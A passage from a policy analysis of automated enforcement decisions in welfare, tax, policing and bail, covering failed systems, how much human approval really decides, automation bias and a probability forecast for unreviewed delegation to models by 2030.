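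*Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) gives the widest count of failures, listing 61 automated systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled. The list covers policing and child protection as well as benefits. The most common reason for stopping a system was the agency's own doubt about whether it worked, so scandals probably account for a minority of reversals. But nobody knows how many systems the 61 came from, so the share of systems that were paused or cancelled is unknown.

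A yearly rate can be calculated for American red light cameras because the number of communities using them is known. It fell from about 540 in 2012 to under 400 a decade later, a net loss of roughly 3% a year. The rate at which communities dropped cameras must have been higher if others were still adopting them. Cameras are an imperfect guide to refund refusals, but a rate in the low single digits looks much more plausible than 22%.

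Any such rate also treats a stop as final. Robodebt itself stopped and restarted in 2017.

### What the agencies did next

None of these governments gave up on using software to choose whom to check. Only months after agreeing to the refunds, Services Australia, the renamed agency that had run Robodebt, announced a new programme to match benefit records against payroll data (iTnews, *Services Australia prepares to match payroll data to prevent overpayments*). A law journal article, *Services Australia's Single Touch Payroll Program*, judges the new programme better in some ways but sees continuing problems with transparency and accountability.

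The agency later tested AI for predicting fraudulent claims and deciding which debts to pursue first, according to Information Age's *Services Australia releases AI and automation strategy*. The agency described the debt pilot as a way of ordering staff's work. The digital rights advocate Asher Wolf objected that a prediction always involves a decision about whom to pursue. Both are right on the scale used here, because the pilot was level 1 for the debt itself but came close to deciding the order of the queue. Services Australia now promises in its *Automation and Artificial Intelligence Transparency Statement* that a human makes the final decision wherever AI assists.

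Michigan similarly kept using MiDAS to process claims, but staff resumed making the fraud findings. The Dutch tax authority went furthest towards manual work, since it dropped its childcare model and has had to examine tens of thousands of compensation claims one by one. After SyRI, the Dutch parliament passed a broader law on data sharing between agencies, which critics called "Super SyRI". It took effect in 2025. So governments have usually kept the automated selection of cases and put a person back in the process before any penalty is imposed.

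Australia's next failure shows how fragile that repair can be. Its Targeted Compliance Framework, introduced in 2018, penalises job seekers who miss appointments or fail to apply for enough jobs. Until 2022 the law required officials to reduce or cancel the benefit after persistent failures without a reasonable excuse. Parliament then gave officials a choice, so that they had to consider each person's circumstances first, but the software kept cancelling payments without this step. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) reports that 964 people lost their payments this way before the employment department, DEWR, paused these cancellations in July 2024. Another 45 lost theirs afterwards, under a related provision.

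Unlike in the speed camera case, where legislators had removed discretion to suit the camera, here they restored it and nobody changed the code. The royal commission was taking evidence on Robodebt for part of the time that the code remained unchanged. The Ombudsman also found that internal quality checks had missed the error, and that there was a significant delay between discovering it and pausing the cancellations.

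The Point's *Welfare advocates criticise federal government response to report* (2026) reports that the government then committed A$44 million, mostly for human decision-makers. On 26 October 2026, after an interruption of a little over two years, DEWR restarted two of the paused penalties, and it expects to restart the rest in early 2027. Welfare groups had urged the government to abandon the plan because they thought the legal problems were unresolved and the safeguards too weak, according to The Point's *Centrelink penalties resume amid warnings of unlawful payment cancellations and inadequate safeguards* (2026).

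### Did anyone else slow down?

In October 2015, two months after Michigan stopped, the US Department of Labor reminded every state that a computer match alone cannot justify a finding against a claimant. Services Australia paused automation in welfare claims after Robodebt. Tse (2026), in *ATO claps back at 'Robodebt' allegations*, reports that in November 2026 the Australian tax office paused "nudge" letters to employers about unpaid pension contributions after press reports compared them to Robodebt. Treasurer Jim Chalmers said the office was improving its processes. It now seems that an Australian programme can be paused just because it is compared to Robodebt, even if it collects money from companies rather than people on benefits.

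Evidence that delegation continues despite such reversals is at least as strong. The Dutch student finance agency, whose predecessor's automated grants Bovens and Zouridis described, used a risk profile to choose which students to investigate for falsely claiming to live away from home. It used the profile until 2023, three years after the SyRI judgment and more than two after the cabinet fell over childcare benefit. The profile had singled out students with a migrant background, though it did not use nationality as a criterion, and the government set aside €61 million to repay more than 10,000 students. In Australia, *A new framework for automated decision-making in government*, an MP's policy paper, cites reports that software calculates aged care and disability support packages and that no official can override the result.

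Tax administrations abroad have not visibly paused their adoption of AI. The share using it more than doubled between 2018 and 2023, the years in which three of these four systems collapsed. This is weak evidence about level 4, because the surveys do not cover it and administrations may have become more careful about penalties in the meantime.

The scandals may have had narrower lasting effects than the outrage suggested. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government consider a body with power to audit automated decisions, as well as the legal framework on which Australia has since consulted. Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms protect individuals better but do little about the deeper reasons governments build such schemes. One of those reasons was plainly the desire for budget savings, which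 finance ministries still want.

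## How much an official's approval still decides

Much of the newer enforcement AI comes with the same assurance Australia gave after Robodebt, that a person makes the final decision. These systems are level 2, meaning the system proposes an outcome and an official confirms it. How much this protects people depends on what the official does before confirming.

*Formal delegation* is the level that the law or the agency's own description gives to a decision. *Actual delegation* is the level at which the outcome is settled. If an auditor signs every drafted refusal without opening the invoices, the refusals are formally at level 2 but actually at level 3. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) object to the phrase "human in the loop" for this reason, arguing that people use it to make a system sound safe without examining what the human does.

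### Two authorities with the same override rate

The *override rate* is the share of a system's proposals that the reviewing official rejects or changes. If auditors reject or alter 30 of 1,000 drafted refusals, the rate is 3%. An agency can easily calculate it from its own logs, and a court that applied the SCHUFA test to a tax authority would probably want to see it. The rate may be low because the system is nearly always right or because officials are not checking its proposals.

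Suppose a tax authority's system proposes 10,000 penalties a month. Five reviewers with 150 hours each have 45,000 minutes in total, or 4.5 minutes per case. A proper review might take 20 minutes, because the reviewer has to open the file, read the taxpayer's letter and check the evidence. If the reviewers check 2,000 cases properly, they have about 37 seconds for each of the other 8,000.

Suppose that one proposal in ten is wrong, that a proper review catches 80% of errors, and that a 37-second glance catches none. If the reviewers choose their 2,000 cases at random, those cases contain 200 errors, and the reviewers catch 160 of them. A second authority has enough staff to review every case, and its system is wrong in only 2% of them.

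| | First authority | Second authority |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 5 | about 22 |
| Wrong proposals | 1,000 | 200 |
| Cases reviewed properly | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Errors caught | 160 | 160 |
| Override rate | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Wrong penalties sent out | 840 | 40 |

An outsider who saw only the override rates could not tell these authorities apart, but their managers could test the reviewers by mixing 100 deliberately wrong proposals into the queue and withdrawing them before they affected anyone. The first authority's reviewers would catch about 16 and the second's about 80.

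The override rate also does not account for how often officials would have agreed with the AI without seeing its advice. *From Text to Trust* (2025) measured this kind of agreement in an experiment on predicting people's incomes and whether offenders would reoffend. Suppose a system proposes refusing 100 claims, and auditors who see its drafts refuse 95 of them. If auditors working alone would have refused 85, the system has changed the outcome in only about ten, although the 5% override rate suggests near-total deference. Yu and Talwalkar (2025), in *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI*, define reliance as the rate at which people replace their initial judgement with the AI's recommendation. That comes closer to measuring delegation, but an agency can calculate it only if it records what officials thought before they saw the recommendation.

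### Do officials defer to machines?

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system's output and discount evidence against it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a review of earlier research, distinguishes following bad advice from missing problems that the system did not flag. The override rate cannot include missed problems, because the reviewer has no proposal to override.

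Workload makes the bias worse. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises research on aviation, medicine and the military which found that people are especially likely to skip their own checks when they have a lot to attend to. In a randomised experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They corrected fewer of the wrong ones when a correction took extra work, or when they already thought well of AI. An agency that lets reviewers approve with one click but requires a written justification for disagreeing therefore lowers its own override rate.

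Results are less uniform in experiments modelled on public decisions. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc asked participants to judge a teacher after seeing a prediction that contradicted other evidence. Participants who believed the prediction came from an algorithm gave it no more weight than those who believed it came from a human expert, contrary to what automation bias would predict. In a second study, they varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants tended to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether it supposedly came from an algorithm or an expert. This pattern, called *selective adherence*, is worrying in enforcement because a reviewer with such a prejudice would approve the errors that fit it.

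In a Dutch experiment reported in *‘Just like I thought’* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023), 124 street-level police officers each received up to three scenarios (a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing), for 294 responses. The officers chose one of two places to cut off the offenders' escape. A mock AI system recommended one of the two, with or without an explanation. Earlier interviews with police had shown which location most officers would favour. Cash machine robbers, for example, usually flee in fast cars by the motorway.

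Officers trusted advice that matched their professional judgement more than advice that contradicted it, at about 5.25 against 4.87 on a seven-point scale. Explanations made no statistically significant difference. The researchers conclude that police use AI to confirm what they already think rather than following it blindly.

The numbers support a weaker conclusion. Officers' trust in advice that went against their judgement was still well above the midpoint of 4. Each extra point of trust raised the odds that an officer would follow the advice by about 28%, so a gap of 0.4 points implies a difference in odds of only about 10%. The officers also used the system three times at most. Selten and colleagues note that automation bias arises mainly among people who have long worked with highly reliable systems, and a single survey cannot reproduce that experience.

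### Advice from a chatbot

Some of the most detailed recent evidence on language models comes from welfare advice. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles non-profits on 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about food stamp rules. A control group of 31 worked alone and got 49% right. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside every question. The researchers had fixed the suggestions in advance, so that the chatbot was right 53% of the time for some caseworkers and always right for others.

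On average, the suggestions raised caseworkers' accuracy by 21 percentage points, to 70%. Even the worst chatbots, which were right between 53% and 73% of the time, added eight points. But wrong suggestions led caseworkers to give up answers they would have got right alone. On 35 questions where some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion, those working alone got 38% right. A correct suggestion raised that to 73%, and a wrong one cut it to about 19%. The fall was steepest on easy questions, where accuracy dropped by roughly two-thirds from 75%, although that group had only four questions.

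Participants also could not tell a good chatbot from a bad one, as the correlation between its perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04, which is practically zero. They reported following about 70% of the suggestions, and their agreement did not vary significantly with the chatbot's quality. An agency monitoring the override rate would have seen about 30% regardless of how good the advice was.

These caseworkers advise applicants and have no power to refuse them, and the experiment gave them no feedback to learn from. More than a third failed an attention check. Gosciak and colleagues kept them in the main results, reasoning that real caseworkers also have competing demands on their attention. Caseworkers do not necessarily rely on AI more as they gain experience with it. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*, which summarises a trial and a 14-week pilot of a caseworker chatbot in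 Los Angeles, reports that use tended to decline and that adoption needs continued support from the organisation.

### Judges and bail

Bail decisions provide evidence from real cases where someone's liberty was at stake. After an arrest in the United States, a judge may decide whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Some courts give the judge a *pretrial risk score*, which predicts whether a defendant will get into trouble if released. A score alone is level 1, and a score with a recommendation to release or detain is level 2.

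According to Plausibly Exogenous' *Algorithmic Help* (2023), Kentucky judges were already seeing defendants' scores when they also began receiving recommendations in June 2011. They received recommendations only for defendants whose scores fell below a cut-off. The economist Alex Albright used the change as a natural experiment and found that a recommendation for lenient bail terms increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. For example, if 50 of 100 borderline defendants would have received lenient terms without the recommendation, 65 to 70 would receive them with it.

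The judges already had the scores, so the recommendation itself seems to have changed their decisions. Albright suggests that it made mistakes less damaging to them. A judge whose released defendant goes on to commit a crime can point to the official advice. Level 2 can therefore change outcomes even when it gives the official no new information. The Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges decisions about bail* accordingly treats predictions and recommendations as separate steps on a scale of reliance on algorithms.

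Political pressure also affects how often judges override algorithmic advice. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their behaviour returned to normal shortly afterwards, and misconduct by defendants awaiting trial hardly changed.

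The same three economists also studied whether overrides improve decisions. Nobody can observe what a detained person would have done if released, so they developed statistical methods to deal with the missing outcomes. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found that 90% of judges in one American city did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of those judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

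This is strong evidence against treating every override as a sign that oversight works, but weaker evidence that judges should stop overriding. The comparison measures how well judges predict misconduct, and a judge may knowingly accept a higher risk because detention would make a defendant lose a job or leave children without a parent. Davis's definition of discretion covers this choice. Even if an algorithm estimates the risk better than the judge, that doesn't justify letting it decide how much risk warrants jail.

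### Police and immigration officers

Overrides can also undo corrections that designers built into a tool. People report crime more readily in some neighbourhoods than in others, so crime reports alone give a distorted picture of where crime happens. In preliminary work on Colombian police, González, De Martini and colleagues find that a predictive tool that corrects for this does not improve predictions, because officers who overlook the distortion override the corrections. The override rate in such a case would look like evidence of effective review, even though the overrides restored the original error.

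General-purpose AI, meaning language models that can attempt almost any task described in words, raises a more basic problem. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, argue that police rules on human review are based on older tools that do a single job. A facial recognition system produces a match with a known error rate, and the officer adds information the system lacks, such as the fact that the suspect was in hospital that day. A language model that writes an assessment of a suspect does the officer's own analytical work. To find an error in it, the officer must already know the correct analysis or work it out, so an officer who reviews the assessment properly gains little from the tool.

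Relins and Birks add that a model's stated reasons often do not reflect what produced its answer, so a reviewer can't rely on them as a check. They also don't think forces can solve the problem by reserving careful review for high-stakes uses, because a summary of an incident report looks like routine paperwork until a supervisor relies on it when deciding whether to escalate a concern about someone's safety. They recommend that police forces pause operational use of these models until researchers have evidence on specific policing tasks.

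Relins and Birks's argument is persuasive about omissions but overstated about everything else. When a model summarises 40 witness statements and proposes an arrest, an officer can check a quotation in a minute if the summary links to the page, without repeating the analysis. But the officer would have to read all 40 statements to discover that the summary left out the one containing an alibi. The research reviewed in *Trusting the Tool* fits this distinction, since explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the output was easy compared with doing the task alone, and could otherwise increase it. Relins and Birks report no experiment in which officers reviewed such summaries, so the size of the problem is still a guess.

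Checking a random sample would not fully answer them either. A force could have officers redo one case in 20 from scratch and still save most of the time. It would learn how often the model errs, but that would not help someone wrongly arrested in one of the other 19 cases.

In immigration control, how a case reaches an officer can influence the officer before they read it. Under a rule like Canada's, which leaves visa refusals to officers, an officer who knows that software passes the easy files may read the rest more suspiciously.

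Officers also get uneven feedback on detention decisions. An officer who releases someone who then disappears will probably hear about it, while an officer who detains someone who would have kept every appointment never finds out. If the system proposes detention, agreeing is both safer and easier for the officer. If it proposes release, the advice gives an officer inclined to agree some protection from blame, as it seems to have done for Kentucky's judges. A change in what the system recommends could therefore alter how many people a state detains, even if the law stays the same and an official still signs every order.

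### What officials can add

Some evidence supports human review. In Michigan, MiDAS's fraud findings were wrong about half as often when staff had played some part in them. Staff may have handled clearer cases, which could explain some of the difference, but a gap that large is hard to explain by selection alone. Amsterdam developed its welfare model carefully, yet the model did no better than caseworkers.

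The 10% of judges in the bail study who beat the algorithm were more likely to use relevant information it did not have and less likely to overreact to striking events, which may explain their advantage. Angelova and colleagues call this evidence suggestive, but it matches what practitioners report. One medical expert told Yu and Talwalkar that the best clinicians adapt their decisions to the patient, whatever the statistics favour.

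If that is right, officials add most when they know something the system does not. An auditor who has visited the phone exporter's warehouse and seen whether it holds any phones can correct a score based on invoices. A reviewer at headquarters who has the same data as the model can contribute only attention and a sense of the law, and has 4.5 minutes to apply them. Agencies tend to put reviewers where cases queue, often far from the people who have met the taxpayer.

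A human check can also make a good system worse. In the chatbot experiment, caseworkers who received only correct suggestions got just 65% of the hardest questions right, because they rejected so many of the suggestions. Somebody entitled to benefits loses as much when a caseworker rejects good advice as when one accepts bad advice. Critics of automation seldom consider this harm, which will grow as the systems improve.

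### What makes a review count

**Time** is the first condition, because the others have little effect without it. In the example above, properly reviewing every penalty would take about 22 reviewers instead of five, and an authority that bought the system to save staff will be reluctant to pay for the extra reviewers.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that approving every decision turns into rubber-stamping as volume rises, and recommends individual approval only for decisions above some value or affecting vulnerable people. The five reviewers could spend 20 minutes on each of the 1,500 most damaging penalties and on each of 500 others chosen at random, which would take 667 of their 750 hours. The random sample would let the authority estimate the system's error rate. The other 8,000 penalties would in practice be at level 3, and an honest authority would report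 them that way.

*Trusting the Tool* reports that reviewers rely less on an AI system's proposal when they form their own view before seeing it. Working in this order loses much of the time the system saves, so it suits a random sample of cases better than the whole queue. It also shows how often officials would have reached the same decision without the system.

Reviewers should give reasons when they agree with the system's proposal as well as when they disagree, so that approving is not easier. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends documenting both and auditing a sample of the agreements. Each reason also has to be specific to the case, because a reviewer can paste "evidence supports proposal" into 10,000 files as quickly as they can click a button.

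**Access to the file** means that the official can see the taxpayer's own letter and the original invoices. Whether officials will have this access is the open question in the IRS pilot, where an agent may summarise what a taxpayer sends in. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* that AI agents compiling evidence inevitably make small discretionary choices about what to include and how to present it. They examined 1,304 papers on tests for AI agents and found no test that met all their criteria for public-sector use, such as realistic tasks and measures of cost and fairness. An authority therefore can't look up how often an agent's summaries leave out something important, and has to compare summaries with originals itself to find out.

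The accused also needs access. A legal practitioner told Yu and Talwalkar that defence lawyers could once cross-examine the probation officer or expert who assessed a defendant's risk of reoffending, but now receive a score that nobody can question.

**Freedom to disagree** depends on what happens to officials who use it. An auditor whose manager counts closed cases loses time on every override, as does one who must justify overrides to a supervisor but not approvals. The American judges had full formal freedom to disagree, but an approaching election still changed their decisions.

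Even a well-designed review can become less effective over time. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that long use of AI erodes the skills overseers need, and that people who repeatedly approve an agent's requests stop paying close attention. They recommend rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue, and keeping up their skills in the underlying work. Much of their evidence on agents comes from software developers, so its bearing on tax auditors or police is uncertain, but the mechanism is plausible and resembles the loss of experienced auditors through retirement.

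Once its high-risk rules apply, the EU's AI Act will require that overseers of listed police and migration systems can interpret an output, override or disregard it, and stay alert to automation bias. Mitchell and colleagues object that frameworks of this kind include little on whether overseers can realistically do all this for each decision. A police force could formally meet the requirement with a trained officer, a manual and an override button, yet give that officer less than five minutes per case.

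## Building the forecast

A forecaster has to specify what the question counts as delegation before estimating any numbers. For example, an authority whose reviewers spend 37 seconds on most cases can truthfully say that a person approves every penalty, but some definitions would still count those decisions as delegated.

### A question that can be settled

Suppose the question is whether, by the end of 2030, at least half (29) of the 58 administrations in the OECD's tax comparison will let a model choose audit or penalty cases without prior human review.

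"Model" should mean software trained on past cases. If fixed rules counted, automatic penalties for late returns would qualify, and the answer might already be yes. "Choose" should mean that the audit notice goes out, or the penalty takes effect, before any official has opened the file. Decisions not to enforce, such as accepting a return unread because its score was low, belong in a separate question. To exclude small trials, the model should choose at least one in twenty of an administration's audits or penalties for one of the main taxes.

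Neither ISORA nor ITTI has a question about this. If the OECD keeps to its current timetable, it will publish ISORA answers for fiscal year 2030 in late 2032. Unless the surveys add a question by then, a referee will have to search laws, audit reports and court rulings in 58 jurisdictions, and count an administration as a "no" if the search finds nothing. That rule will miss some systems. More than half of the AI uses the IRS had listed were absent from its public inventory, so a final count just under 29 would be hard to trust.

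### Which past cases to compare

A forecast usually starts from a reference class, a set of similar past cases, and here the result depends almost entirely on which class the forecaster chooses. The number of these tax administrations using AI for any purpose rose from five to 40 in seven years. A forecaster who treated unreviewed penalties as one more use of AI would expect half of the administrations to adopt them by 2030. But no tax administration is publicly known to let a model impose discretionary penalties without review, and a forecaster who looked only at that record would put the chance of adoption near zero.

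The second class is closer to the question, but it contains no cases, so it can only set an upper limit. It is more useful for estimating how often an administration starts unreviewed selection. The spread of older tools suggests how fast others might follow. Process automation, for example, would take about eight years to go from a tenth to nine-tenths of its eventual users, and so about four years to go from a tenth to half. If unreviewed selection spread at that speed, about six of the 58 administrations would already have to be doing it for half to be doing it by the end of 2030.

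There seems to be no published probability to compare this forecast with. Official AI scenarios avoid giving probabilities. The OECD's scenarios for 2030 range from a plateau to accelerating progress, and Xavier (2026) notes in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* that they have no probabilities because the evidence can't rule any of them out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a related forecast that self-driving vehicles will still be limited in 2030 because of cultural resistance, infrastructure and regulation. For tax audits, that forecast is useful only as a reminder that capable technology can take a long time to be permitted.

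### Four steps and their values

An administration counts towards the 29 only if it has a suitable model, the law lets the model choose, managers let it do so, and the arrangement is still running at the end of 2030. Each step has low, middle and high values, which apply only to administrations that passed the previous step.

*Technical readiness* means routine use of a trained model that ranks taxpayers. In 2024, about 54% of administrations used AI to detect fraud. The middle value is 75%, on the assumption that about two more administrations will start doing so each year. The low value is 60%, in case growth nearly stops, and the high value is 95%, in case almost every administration that uses AI comes to use it to rank taxpayers.

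*Legal permission* is harder to estimate, because nobody has counted the countries that would allow this. A guess of 40% today seems reasonable. Ferrari Zumbini found that most of eleven legal systems had no general basis for automated decisions, but tax law often has its own rules. The middle value of 50% corresponds to one or two more countries a year. The low value of 30% would follow if more countries copied Italy, which requires a person to decide. The high value of 80% would require courts to treat opening an audit as mere preparation, and legislatures to authorise automated penalties as quickly as Britain did.

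*Deployment* is managers' decision to let the model act. In 2024 about half of the 58 administrations had such a model. If the law allowed half of those to use it unsupervised, about 14 or 15 could have started in each of the past two years. That makes 29 chances with no known case. As a rule of thumb, when there are no cases, three divided by the number of chances gives the upper limit, here about 10% a year. The middle value is half that, 5% a year, or 19% over the four years to the end of 2030. The low value, 1% a year, gives 4% over the same period, and the high value, 20% a year, gives 59%. The high value is above the limit because administrations may copy one another and because software that can read a whole case file is so new.

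*Survival* depends on the hazard rate of reversal. The average system would have run for about two years by the end of 2030, so a rate of 5% a year would leave 90% of systems still running. The 22% rate from the four scandals would leave about 60%, and a rate of 1.3% would leave 97%.

| Step | Low | Middle | High | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical readiness | 60% | 75% | 95% | ITTI answers for 2024 and the growth of AI use |
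| Legal permission | 30% | 50% | 80% | Comparison of eleven legal systems, and judgement |
| Deployment by 2030 | 4% | 19% | 59% | No known case in about 29 chances |
| Survival | 60% | 90% | 97% | Reversal rates of 22%, 5% and 1.3% a year |
| All four multiplied | 0.4% | 6.4% | 43% | |
| Administrations, out of 58 | 0 or 1 | about 4 | about 25 | |

The values in the middle column multiply to 6.4% (0.75 × 0.50 × 0.19 × 0.90). Even with every step at its high value, the count is four short of half.

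The deployment step affects the forecast most. Changing one step at a time, while keeping the other three at their middle values, gives these numbers of administrations.

| Step changed | At its low value | At its high value |
|---|---|---|
| Technical readiness | 3 | 5 |
| Legal permission | 2 | 6 |
| Deployment | 1 | 12 |
| Survival | 2 | 4 |

This table does not show how the law limits delegation. At the middle values, only 37.5% of administrations, about 22, both have a model and are legally allowed to let it decide. Even if all of them did so and none ever stopped, the answer would still be no.

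### From a share to a probability

A forecast that 6.4% of administrations will do this does not imply a 6.4% chance that half of them will. If each administration independently had a 6.4% chance, 29 successes out of 58 would be almost impossible. Reaching 29 would realistically require a common cause, such as much better models combined with budget crises, that raised the probability of several steps at once in many countries.

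A simple way to allow for this is to treat each column as a possible world. Suppose the low column has a 30% chance, the middle 60% and the high 10%. In the high world the expected count is 25, and the chance of reaching 29 or more is about 19%. The other two worlds add almost nothing, so the overall probability is about 2%. Halving the weight on the high world gives 1%, and doubling it gives 4%. A fair forecast is therefore **about 2%, with a range of 1% to 4%**. The weights are judgements, and giving the high column an even chance would raise the forecast to about 10%.

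With the same weights, the chance that at least one of the 58 administrations meets the definition is about 75%, and the chance that at least five do is about 30%. Those thresholds make better questions because a forecaster can learn more when the answer was uncertain beforehand.

The wording of the question affects the probability more than any of the weights do. Suppose an audit also counted as the model's choice when auditors must open the cases ranked highest. Few countries restrict ranking, so the figure for legal permission might be 90%. If half of the eligible administrations worked this way and 95% of the systems survived, about 19 administrations would count. If 80% worked this way, about 30 would. The chance of reaching half would then be about one in five, ten times the chance under the strict wording.

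### Customs searches and detention

For customs, the parallel question is whether at least half of the World Customs Organization's 186 members will let a trained model decide which shipments officers must search. Treaty law doesn't limit who or what picks the shipments, so the probability of legal permission is about 90%. Deployment is also easier, because where officers already have to search whatever a points system marks red, replacing the points with a model doesn't change their job. For that step, 50% seems a fair middle value.

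Readiness is the weakest step in the forecast. Of the 116 services that answered the 2024 survey, 12 had fully deployed AI and 43 were developing it. If half of the 43 finished and a few others caught up, about 30% would be ready by 2030. The high value of 60% requires all 43 to finish and a third of the services that were considering AI in 2024 to do the same. The low value is 12% because the 70 members that did not reply may be further behind. Changing readiness alone from its low value to its high value raises the count from 10 services to 48, more than changing any other step does.

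For detention, by contrast, the main obstacle is legal. Risk scores for defendants have existed for a long time, so many rich countries could be technically ready. But if an AI system's detention order took effect before a judge or official confirmed it, it would conflict with the laws of nearly every democracy and with the EU's right to human intervention in automated police decisions. The estimate for the legal step is 2%, which is a guess. The reference class is the 38 OECD member countries.

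| | Tax audits and penalties | Customs searches | Detention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical readiness | 75% | 30% | 60% |
| Legal permission | 50% | 90% | 2% |
| Deployment by 2030 | 19% | 50% | 10% |
| Survival | 90% | 95% | 80% |
| Expected share of countries | 6% | 13% | 0.1% |
| Chance that at least half do it | about 2% | about 3% | practically zero |

The chance that at least one of the 38 countries lets a model detain people on its own is about 8%. Most of that comes from the high column, where the legal step is set at 10%. A state could let a model release people without review much sooner, just as Canada's visa system approved easy cases and left refusals to officers. The forecast also covers only formal delegation. Judges in Kentucky changed their bail decisions when a recommendation appeared beside the score, and a country could similarly detain many people on a model's recommendations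 while an official signed every order.

### The dispute over pace

People who study AI disagree about how fast institutions adopt it, and most of the disagreement is about the deployment and legal steps. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed societies while remaining tools, and expect its effects to unfold over decades. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan restate the reason in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), arguing that human and organisational change limits the pace more than progress in capabilities does.

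The argument for slow delegation doesn't depend on AI models being weak. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) warn that readers who adopted their view because one new model disappointed them may have misunderstood it. Even if a model matched the country's best auditor tomorrow, the tax authority would still need a statute, a budget, a contract, an appeals procedure and a manager willing to take responsibility for the result. Medicine gives a rough idea of the delay. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI that diagnoses as accurately as doctors in research settings often needs three to five more years before widespread use. If a model matched good auditors in 2027, the same delay would put widespread use between 2030 and 2032.

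The case for expecting rapid delegation starts with how quickly people have taken up AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), which presents both sides, cites ChatGPT's 100 million users within two months of its launch. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025), from the company that makes the Claude models, says that 40% of American employees use AI at work, twice the share of two years earlier, and that the internet took about five years to reach the level of adoption AI reached in two. But employees can start using a chatbot without a legislature's approval, so these figures are better evidence that auditors will use AI to summarise files on their own initiative than that an authority will change who makes enforcement decisions.

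A stronger version of the argument is that advanced AI may remove the obstacles itself, by adapting to an organisation and solving its own deployment problems. In tax administration, an AI agent could write the test records that inspectors complained were missing at the IRS, draft an impact assessment or move data off an old computer system. But it can't pass a law or take the blame for a wrongful penalty. Agents might therefore shorten the queue of approved projects a good deal without changing which projects an authority may approve.

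AI capability is improving very fast. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures it by *time horizon*. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that a model completes with a given reliability, often 50%. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's mainly software tasks double about every 3.6 months. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

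A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold in a year. The OECD published its survey answers for 2023 about two years late, and at that rate the horizon grows a hundredfold in two years. After a tribunal loss, Britain took about three years to authorise tax decisions by computer, long enough for a thousandfold increase. A law drafted for one generation of models will therefore apply to several later ones. Members of the OECD working group on AI agents in government also complain that capabilities are developing faster than the arrangements for governing them, and *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) adds that procurement moves too slowly.

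The trend in AI time horizons looks solid, though the horizons themselves are less certain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation tried. Plausible errors in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but that shift equals only about four months of progress at the current pace. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AIs and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

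METR (2026) warned in January that the time-horizon figure describes the human labour an AI can replace with a 50% success rate, not how long it can work on its own. A refund claim that takes two working days is well within 27 hours, but no tax authority could defend penalties that were wrong half the time. Much of the progress has also come in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. The staff also rated newer models "borderline above the bar" on that design work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year before, so judgement is improving too. Deciding whether an exporter should have known about a fraud is closer to these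 tasks than to a coding problem whose answer a computer can check.

AI performance on real work inside companies lags further behind. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the lengths of tasks that AI can complete with 80% success. It finds that estimates extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times what OpenAI measures on its internal work and 41 times what Google measures on its own. If the internal figures also doubled every 3.6 months, they would reach the current METR-based estimates in about a year and a half, but Naam says they are growing more slowly and the gap is widening.

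In the tax forecast, faster progress in capability has little direct effect. If all 58 administrations had an excellent model by 2030, the middle estimate would rise from four administrations to five. For progress to have a larger effect, it would also have to lead managers to trust the models and legislatures to authorise them. Even with readiness, law and survival at their high values, about a quarter of the eligible administrations would have to start delegating each year for half of the 58 to be doing so by the end of 2030.

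Staff cuts could push managers to delegate, as the IRS chief's call for an "AI-first IRS" suggests, although the IRS also lost many of the people who build AI. Rivalry between states could push legislators the same way. Both pressures are real, but neither has yet produced a known case, so Narayanan and Kapoor's slower view fits the strict question better through 2030. The faster view seems closer to the truth for drafting refusals and ranking cases, which need few new laws.

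### Targets with dates

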